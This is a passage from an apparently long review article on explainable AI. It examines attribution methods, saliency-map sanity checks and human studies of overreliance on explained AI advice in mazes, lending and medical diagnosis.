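| Deletion | 1 | 1 | The drop in output when this input alone goes to 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | How fast the output changes as this input moves |
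| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | The average change over both orders of switching |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 | The average gradient on a straight path from the baseline, times the distance moved |

All four calculations are correct. Their results differ because they measure different things, any of which could be called "importance." Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published example in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ, and its creators noted that it wasn't clear which was right.

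The baseline matters as well. Compared with an applicant who has no income, €2,400 a month counts strongly in the applicant's favour, but compared with the bank's average customer it may count against her. In the experiments on eight datasets, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with one common baseline than with another, and Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right one in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model. A bank that shows its officers attribution bars has therefore settled on one meaning of importance, and the officers can't tell which from the bars alone.

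### Testing heat maps by scrambling the model

A heat map is easy to believe when it highlights the object in a picture, but this is weak evidence that the map shows what the model relied on. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some heat maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model.

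Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back towards the image. In another they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. If a heat map looks the same after either change, it can't be showing what the original model had learned.

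| Method | How it works | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would alter the output | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives coarse regions | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Computes the gradient but throws away negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided BackProp | Failed |
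| Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input | Multiply gradients by pixel values | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced this to the multiplication by pixel values, which copies the picture's structure into the map. They also found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

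Other researchers found ways for the failing methods to pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both passed these tests and highlighted the relevant object, so whether a method passes depends partly on the task. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduced a modification in which the possible labels compete for each pixel, and two existing methods passed with this change.

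The most damaging criticism came from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two patches of noise never resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers of a network are scrambled. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, that surface can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, so it should stay blank on the map. Guided BackProp did badly when they scrambled the model, but it clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a different test, which blurs parts of the image and measures the effect on the output.

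Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should respond to what the model has learned, but they object to using this one test to rank or reject methods. Developers continue to rely on the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new image model's heat maps changed a lot after randomisation and suggests on this basis that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees," but a noisy map would also have changed a lot.

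### Shared Interest and overlap with human attention

Checking heat maps one by one is slow, and people tend to pick the striking ones. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, a project at MIT and IBM, automated part of the work by comparing the region a map highlights with the region a person has marked. If S is the set of highlighted pixels and G the set of marked ones, the method computes three scores:

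- overlap = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- share of the marked region that the map covers = |G ∩ S| / |G|
- share of the highlights that fall inside the marked region = |G ∩ S| / |S|

If a person marks 100 pixels in an image and the heat map highlights 50, of which 40 are inside the mark, there are three scores. The overlap is 0.36 of all the pixels marked or highlighted, 0.4 of the marked pixels, and 0.8 of the highlighted pixels. These scores, together with whether the model was right, give eight patterns that an analyst can use to sort thousands of images.

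| Highlights | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match the marked region | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Cover only part of it | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Cover it and the surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Mostly miss it | Sufficient context | Distractor |

In one "sufficient context" case, a model recognised a snowmobile and the heat map highlighted the helmet. In an "insufficient subset" case, the image showed two whippets in a shopping cart, and the model named the dogs although the label was the cart.

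The overlap score measures plausibility, or how closely a heat map matches what people expect, so a high score does not show that the map is faithful to the model. A map that only traces outlines will overlap well with a marked object whatever the model is using, while a faithful map will overlap badly if the model relies on the background. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits any unfaithfulness in the heat maps, and Boggust repeats the caution in MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*. The marked regions are also an imperfect record of human reasoning. People can often recognise a dog from its face alone, but the box surrounds the whole dog.

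A machine-learning researcher who tried Shared Interest on beer reviews was reassured that the highlighted words mostly fell inside the sentences people had marked. But a better argument for the highlighting method, which the researcher had helped develop, is that it selects a set of words that is enough by itself for the model to reach its prediction with 85% confidence. That would be true even if the words fell outside the marked sentences.

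### What happens when people see them

Even a perfectly faithful display can make errors harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only its inputs and the same predictions. People who saw the weights of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

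Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and the two combined against AI support without explanations in a study of 274 people. They found no evidence that any of the three improved any form of reliance. People relied more on wrong advice when the explanations included examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the model easier to understand.

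In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. About half also saw SHAP scores. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its input data until it was right on only half of the cars shown. On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from wrong to right 0.6 times, so seeing the AI's answers made them slightly less accurate.

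After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to harmful switches:

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
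| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, people who find the AI transparent are better at resisting its errors. But they also trust it more and feel less responsible, and these effects outweigh the benefit. The total for helpful switches was almost identical, at 0.174. This looks like the effect of the persuasive explanation in the example with 100 decisions, which led people to accept more advice of every kind.

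The evidence that SHAP scores themselves did harm is much weaker. The correlation between seeing the scores and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The study randomized who saw the scores but not who found the AI transparent, and people who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly afterwards to justify doing so.

### When the explanation is wrong and the advice is right

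An unfaithful explanation may also teach people something false about the task. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with written rationales instead of attributions. In the study, 160 people sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. The advice they received was always right, but some of the explanations, all written by GPT-4o, were wrong. The wrong ones described features visible in the photograph as marks of another style. Participants sorted twelve buildings with their assigned help and six without any, then described each style in their own words.

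| Help during the task | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues report that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but their figures don't establish this. People who had read wrong explanations were afterwards nine points less accurate than those who had read right ones, a gap that could be due to chance, and only two points less accurate than those who had received advice alone. They also still did 11 points better than before the task. There is firmer evidence that wrong explanations led to lower accuracy than right ones while people had help, and to worse descriptions of the styles than advice alone. People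 can apparently learn the right answers from an AI along with bad reasons for them, which would matter to a bank whose junior officers learn the job from its model. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a study of 136 people identifying birds, found that wrong explanations also affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with it.

### The case for attributions as developers' tools

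Defenders of attributions can accept much of this and reply that the displays are for developers. An officer has to act on one application and usually can't check the explanation. A developer can look at thousands of cases, form a suspicion and test it on the model, so a misleading map does little harm beyond wasting some time.

The case studies of Shared Interest support this. A dermatologist spent half an hour with a model that classified skin lesions as cancerous or benign, and at first thought it did "a pretty good job." After sorting the images by overlap, the dermatologist found many where the highlights fell on surrounding skin or on artefacts in the photograph. The artefacts appeared only in images of benign lesions, so the model could use them to get the right answer in this dataset, but it would fail on a patient whose cancerous lesion was photographed with one. The dermatologist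 decided to discard the model. The researcher with the beer reviews found that single words such as "beautiful" could produce a high score for appearance, and found wrongly marked reviews that earlier manual checks had missed.

Neither case had a comparison group, so neither shows that attributions find faults faster than other methods would. The dermatologist's reaction also shows how easily people can read a heat map in the model's favor. When the highlights spread beyond the edge of a lesion, the doctor wondered whether the model had noticed subtle changes in the skin that people miss. That may be true, since cancer cells can lie outside the visible lesion, but no one can tell from the heat map whether this explains the highlights or whether the model or the map is at fault. A developer could investigate by replacing the surrounding skin in the image and running the model again.

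The reply also depends on choosing a suitable method. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a map which doesn't change with the model's weights is useless for debugging, and the impossibility theorem applies to developers too. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question, such as whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis, and choosing or designing a method to answer it directly.

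## The maze experiments and the cost of checking an explanation

A developer who distrusts a heat map can test it by altering the image and running the model again, but a loan officer usually has only the explanation on the screen. In many experiments, explanations have made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out why earlier studies could miss this. In nearly all the studies they reviewed, explanations had raised people's accuracy, but the AI was better at the task than the people. As with the fake hotel reviews, people could raise their scores just by following the AI more often. On photographs of meals, for example, people alone scored 46%, the AI 75%, and people with the AI 74%.

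Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions. On every task, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't significantly increase this gain. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

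Highlighting the evidence for both answers didn't solve the problem. In a pilot study with 150 people, it led to less overreliance than highlighting only the evidence for the AI's answer, but people did worse overall. A later version that explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

### How the maze experiments worked

Many researchers blamed such results on cognitive bias or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed instead that people had little reason to study the explanations. Reading a review takes a few seconds, and checking whether the highlighted words justify the AI's verdict takes about as long.

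To test this, they needed a task whose difficulty they could vary separately from the explanation's, so they chose mazes with four exits, only one of which was correct. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Participants practised with feedback, then did the main set without it, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

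| Explanation | What people saw | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path | A line from the start to the AI's exit | The line went through a wall |
| Written directions | "Left, up, right, up…" | One of the steps went through a wall |
| Incomplete path | A highlighted line | The line stopped at the wall |
| Two-colour path | A highlighted line | The line turned blue after the wall |

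The five studies had 731 participants in total. Vasconcelos and colleagues report most of the results as coefficients from a statistical model and don't give the unit. Judging by their size, the coefficients are probably log-odds, and the last column below converts them on that assumption. For example, a value of 5.7 in that column would mean that the share of wrong advice people accepted fell from 50% to 15%.

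| What reduced overreliance | Mazes | Estimated reduction (95% interval) | Odds of accepting wrong advice divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
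| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

Highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, and the effect appeared again in the 114-person study that varied the bonus. Participants with highlights also solved more of the hard mazes. Written directions described the same kind of route but were no better than no explanation in mazes of any size.

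The results for the smaller mazes are less conclusive than they look. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that highlights make no difference in easy mazes, but the interval around their estimate is wide enough to include the effect they found in hard ones. There was also probably little overreliance to reduce in easy mazes. Without explanations, people accepted wrong advice less often there than in medium mazes, by an estimated gap as large as that between 2% and 50%.

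The two-colour path had the largest effect. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But a program that can change the line's colour at a wall has already detected the error, so it could look for another exit instead of showing the user the mistake.

The last study measured how many credits 76 people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer for doing it with an explanation as well. The offer for a maze with an explanation started at 50 credits, fell to 25 if the person accepted it or rose to 75 if they didn't, and kept adjusting over five choices. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for highlights than for written directions. They gave up about 17 more for highlights in medium mazes than in easy ones. These amounts were tiny, since 100 credits in a medium maze were worth ten cents.

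### The cost-benefit argument

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by treating overreliance as a choice. Their argument has four steps.

1. Someone who receives advice can trust it, check it with the help of the explanation, or do the task alone.
2. Trusting takes almost no effort, but it gives a wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong. Checking and doing the task take effort and give a better chance of being right.
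3. People tend to choose whichever option seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, although they may not weigh this up consciously.
4. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only when it makes checking the best option for people who would otherwise have trusted the AI.

The argument can be put in numbers. Let V be the value of a right answer, p the share of cases on which the AI is right, d the effort of doing the task and c the effort of checking the explanation. Suppose that people who check or do the task always end up with the right answer, and that those who find an error then have to do the task themselves. The three options are worth

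- trusting: pV
- doing the task: V − d
- checking: V − c − (1 − p)d.

Checking beats trusting when c < (1 − p)(V − d). The table uses invented values and assumes the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving an easy maze takes 1 unit of effort, and solving a hard one takes 5. Checking a highlighted path takes 0.5 units, and checking written directions for a hard maze takes 3.

| Situation | Trust | Do the task | Check | Best option |
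|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, no explanation, V = 10 | 8 | 9 | – | Do the task |
| Easy maze, highlighted path, V = 10 | 8 | 9 | 9.3 | Check |
| Hard maze, no explanation, V = 10 | 8 | 5 | – | Trust |
| Hard maze, highlighted path, V = 10 | 8 | 5 | 8.5 | Check |
| Hard maze, written directions, V = 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | Trust |
| Hard maze, no explanation, V = 40 | 32 | 35 | – | Do the task |

This reproduces the main findings. In the easy maze, nobody trusts the AI blindly even without an explanation, so the highlights save some effort but prevent no errors. In the hard maze, the highlights lead people to check the AI's answer instead of trusting it blindly, but the written directions don't. A large enough reward makes people solve the maze themselves.

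The formula also implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right 95% of the time, trusting it in the hard maze would be worth 9.5 and checking the highlighted path 9.25, so people would stop checking even an explanation that is easy to read. The maze studies kept the AI's accuracy at 80%, so they did not test this.

The argument's weak point is that researchers can rarely measure the effort of checking before they see the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues began two earlier studies in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because the expected effect did not appear to be large. Their explanation is that five paragraphs were not much harder than one, since many participants wrote that they had skimmed for key words. That is plausible,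 but before running the studies they had chosen five paragraphs as the hard version.

The explanations in the maze experiments were also unusually good, because every wrong answer came with a path through a wall and every right answer with a valid path. Real explanations are not guaranteed to show whether an answer is right, and reading them can take longer than doing the task. Researchers have since tested this risk with the long reasoning traces of language models. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few methods whose output takes much less work to check than the task takes to do.

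### A maze, a sum and a forecast

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can produce synergy only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their view, whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant to the decision.

A maze is the ideal case for checking an explanation. Finding a path may require exploring many dead ends, but anyone can follow a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science, called NP-complete, whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. But if the question is whether a maze has any way out, checking a path can only confirm that it does, because a faulty path doesn't rule out a valid one elsewhere.

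Explanations are most useful when checking the answer is both possible and easy. Some explanations let a person check everything but save no work. Suppose an AI adds up a column of 20 numbers and shows the running total after each one. A person can check every step, but only by adding up the column themselves. Other arithmetic is more like a maze. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error, but checking the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication.

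The loan officer can't check the forecast when making the decision, because the applicant hasn't yet repaid or defaulted. The officer can check only parts of the explanation. If it cites two missed payments, the officer can look for them in the file and might find that they belong to another customer. If the applicant did miss them, the officer still doesn't know whether the applicant will miss more.

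Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, which matters for forecasts. A loan officer can benefit from learning that a recommendation is doubtful without having proof that it is wrong. Over 100 applications, an explanation that helped officers pick out the doubtful recommendations would make them better at telling good advice from bad, even if they could never be sure about any single application.

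As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24, 21 showed no synergy, and in the remaining three, people achieved it with or without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Some entries are also open to dispute. For example, they count a study of quiz questions as a success, but an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, listed it as a failure because the AI outperformed top trivia players.

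They also classify written arguments for law school logic questions as unverifiable. Yet in the small experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who read a language model's rationales did better on such questions than the AI alone. Newer models may write arguments whose steps are easier to check. If so, verifiability depends on the quality of the explanation as well as on the task.

### Hard to find and hard to judge

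In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues in Munich found what looks like the opposite of the maze result. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted for and against it.

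All the biographies were short, so they took similar effort to read. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most common answer, the difficulty is

1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people spread evenly over the five professions. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66.

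On the easy biographies, people with highlights accepted the AI's wrong answer less often than people without them. The advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and the estimates imply that it disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people chose the same profession. For the hardest biographies, highlights may have increased overreliance. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the change with difficulty was only just statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) and was not significant for accuracy (p = 0.118).

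The mazes and the biographies were difficult in different ways. A large maze has one clear answer that takes effort to find, and a highlighted path reduces that effort. An ambiguous biography has several plausible answers, and highlighting "patients" and "university" doesn't show whether its subject is a physician or a professor. People who already have a firm opinion can notice that the AI relied on the wrong words, but people who are unsure have nothing to compare the highlights with. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such explanations for large volumes of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. A loan officer, however, needs the most help with borderline applications, which are difficult in the same way as the ambiguous biographies.

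### Making people think first

Designers can also shift the cost-benefit balance by making blind trust take more effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, features that push people to think for themselves before they accept advice. A system might ask for the person's own answer first, or make them wait before it shows an explanation. These features significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone.

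Forcing functions have two drawbacks. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by customer satisfaction would tend to drop the ones that worked. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that the forcing functions made people reject more of the AI's correct advice.

The second drawback can outweigh the benefit. The officer in the example with 100 decisions accepts 85% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. If a forcing function lowered these figures to 75% and 40%, discrimination would improve from 25 to 35 points. With an AI that is right on 80 applications, however, the number of right decisions would fall from 76 to 72, while with an AI that is right on only 50, it would rise from 62.5 to 67.5. A forcing function could therefore worsen decisions at a bank with an accurate model, even if it helped officers distinguish right advice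 from wrong.

Forcing functions helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a personality trait that psychologists measure with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." The reverse may be true for explanations that are easy to check. In the medium mazes, highlights seemed to make more difference to people who scored low on this trait, but Vasconcelos and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis and found no such pattern in the hard mazes.

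### When people would rather not know

All these designs assume that people want to be right and would use an explanation if doing so took little enough effort. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people want explanations at all when one might reveal discrimination. Participants played loan officers for a private American lender, and their choices could determine real loans of $10,000. Rand (2026) describes in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* how 2,512 people compared pairs of unemployed borrowers. The AI estimated the chance of default at less than 10% for one borrower in each pair and more than 90% for the other. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both.

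About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's research summary *Preference for explainable AI* reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

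Chan attributes the difference to wilful ignorance. When an explanation revealed that the AI had marked down a borrower for race or gender, people became more likely to override it, which could cost them their bonus. Those who never looked could follow the profitable advice with a clearer conscience. To check this, Chan ran a version that replaced race and gender with whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, as set out in the registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). The difference between the two bonus groups then almost vanished.

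The bonus explains only a small part of the avoidance, however. More than half of all participants skipped the explanation, and the rate differed by only about nine percentage points between the two bonus groups. Many of the others who skipped it may have thought it wasn't worth reading. The contrast with the mazes still matters for anyone designing incentives, because paying people for right answers made them more careful in the mazes, where an explanation could only help them earn the money. People paid for repaid loans became less willing to look at an explanation that might give them a reason to forgo the bonus.

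In a second experiment, which had no moral conflict, people also misjudged what an explanation was worth. Participants saw a borrower who had been out of work for two years and whom the AI had labelled high risk. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap had caused the label. The researchers then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had a good reason to discount the label if the gap had caused it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. Only when the researchers walked them through the reasoning did it rise, by 23.7%.

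## Explained AI advice in medical diagnosis

Doctors, like the loan officer, often have to decide before anyone knows the right answer. But they can compare an AI's explanation with what they learned in training, so we might expect them to notice when the reasons are bad. Researchers have tested this with medical students, family doctors, radiologists and members of the public.

### The medical student experiment

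In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 257 fourth- to sixth-year students at a medical school in Wuhan. Each student worked through 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The cases were prescription questions with five possible answers, although the paper calls the answers diagnoses. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered 73% of the question bank correctly.

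For each case, a student did three things:

1. They read the case and divided 100 percentage points among the five options.
2. They predicted how sure they would be after seeing the AI's advice.
3. They saw the advice and divided the points again.

Students drew cards to determine which of four kinds of advice they would get. The AI gave either a single answer or a set of probabilities, such as 70% for B and 30% for A, each with or without a written explanation.

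The payment rule gave students a reason to report their beliefs honestly. If pⱼ is the share of points on option j, and xⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, the student earned

2 − Σ(pⱼ − xⱼ)² yuan.

A student who put 70% on B and 30% on A would earn 1.82 yuan if B was right and 1.02 if A was. Someone who is 70% sure of B earns the most on average by saying so. Students earned about $15 for an hour's work, and accurate answers also increased a donation to patients with a nerve disease.

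Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of points on the right answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

Some accounts of the experiment give the effects as +4.3 and −4.6 points. Those figures appear in the abstract of another draft, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, but its results table has the same numbers as the one above.

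### The break-even point

Let g be the gain from an explanation when the AI is right, h the loss when it is wrong, and p the share of cases on which the AI is right. The average effect is

pg − (1 − p)h,

which is zero when p = h / (g + h). With g = 6.3 and h = 4.9, the break-even point is 44%.

| AI right on | Average effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| 30% of cases | −1.5 points |
| 44% | 0 |
| 73%, as in the experiment | +3.3 |
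| 90% | +5.2 |

With the figures from the other abstract, the break-even point would be 52% and the gain at 90% would be 3.4 points. The estimates are also uncertain. The break-even point would be 19% using the ends of both 95% intervals most favourable to explanations, and 62% using the least favourable ends.

The calculation assumes that g and h stay the same as the AI improves, which is unlikely. People who know that an AI is right 95% of the time may follow it without an explanation, so adding one would help less. The gain may not appear at all with other students or explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 111 novice medical students, found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

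### Why explanations had this effect

Khanna and colleagues propose that people treat a convincing explanation as evidence that the answer is right. But a language model generates its explanation to fit its answer, so its reasons can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

Their model starts from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let p now stand for the share of points a student first gave to the option that the AI recommends, and μ for the AI's accuracy. When the AI is wrong, the model assumes that it is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong options. The student's new belief in the recommended option is

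pμw / [pμw + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/4].

The weight w is 1 without an explanation and e^(λq) with one, where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily the student is swayed. Suppose a student first gave the AI's option a 10% probability. With μ = 0.73 and no explanation, the student's belief should ideally rise to 55%. An explanation that doubles the weight raises it to 71%, whether the AI is right or wrong.

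Running the formula backwards gives the accuracy an AI would need to justify the students' changes of mind. When the AI was right, students without explanations behaved as if it were 83.9% accurate, and students with explanations behaved as if it were 88.2% accurate. The second figure is about 15 points too high, but most of that excess trust came from the advice itself. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the implied accuracy from 75.8% to 79.2%.

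These results fit the proposed mechanism, but they don't prove that right and wrong explanations were equally convincing. Explanations moved beliefs towards the AI's answer by 2.3 points when that answer was right and 7.7 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues take this as a sign that students became worse at telling good advice from bad. Part of the difference may simply be because students had often chosen the right answer already and had less room to move towards it.

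### What the average hides

The gain of 3.3 points averages over students whose first choice was wrong and students whom the AI misled after they had chosen correctly. The next table divides the cases by whether the student's first choice was right.

| Student's first choice | AI | Before advice | After advice only | After advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
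| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

In the second row, the student knows the answer and the AI is wrong, which is when a hospital most needs a human in the loop. These students lost 44 points when they saw the advice alone, and another 14 when it came with an explanation. The gain came almost entirely from the third row, where the explanation helped persuade students who were wrong.

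By this measure, the students would have done slightly better by always putting all 100 points on the AI's answer. That would have scored 73%, compared with about 71% for students who saw explanations and 68% for those who saw only advice.

Khanna and colleagues also report that explanations harmed students who were competent but unsure of themselves. This group's net loss was only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. A larger problem is that they overstate the benefit of their proposal to give explanations only to less competent users. They credit it with a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for giving everyone explanations, but 4.7 is the gain among the less competent half. If the other half got no explanations, the average gain over all students would be about 2.3 points. Their estimate that explanations for everyone would be worth $1.82 billion a year also looks wrong, since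 their inputs (500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error) produce a figure a hundred times larger.

Showing the AI's uncertainty helped a little. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities put 18.2% on the right answer, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single answer. With explanations, these figures fell to 11.6% and 7.3%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations do more harm when they accompany probabilities, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

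### A biased model in a hospital trial

An earlier trial had cast doubt on explanations as a safeguard. In that trial, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with heat maps as explanations, and 231 saw predictions alone.

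Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that standard AI predictions with heat-map explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided work. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4-point gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it doesn't show how much the heat maps contributed.

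### Doctors and the public judging skin images

A larger study compared several kinds of explanation. Nature Medicine published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by a language model. With the AI's help, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI's 83.3%.

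| What lay people saw | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These changes are measured against people's unaided accuracy. Compared with the prediction alone, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so adding the text improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant, but the text's larger drop when the AI was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

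In one example, the AI had mistaken a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and the language model supported the diagnosis by noting that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so the reason seemed medically sound. A lay reader could see the asymmetry but couldn't judge how much it mattered.

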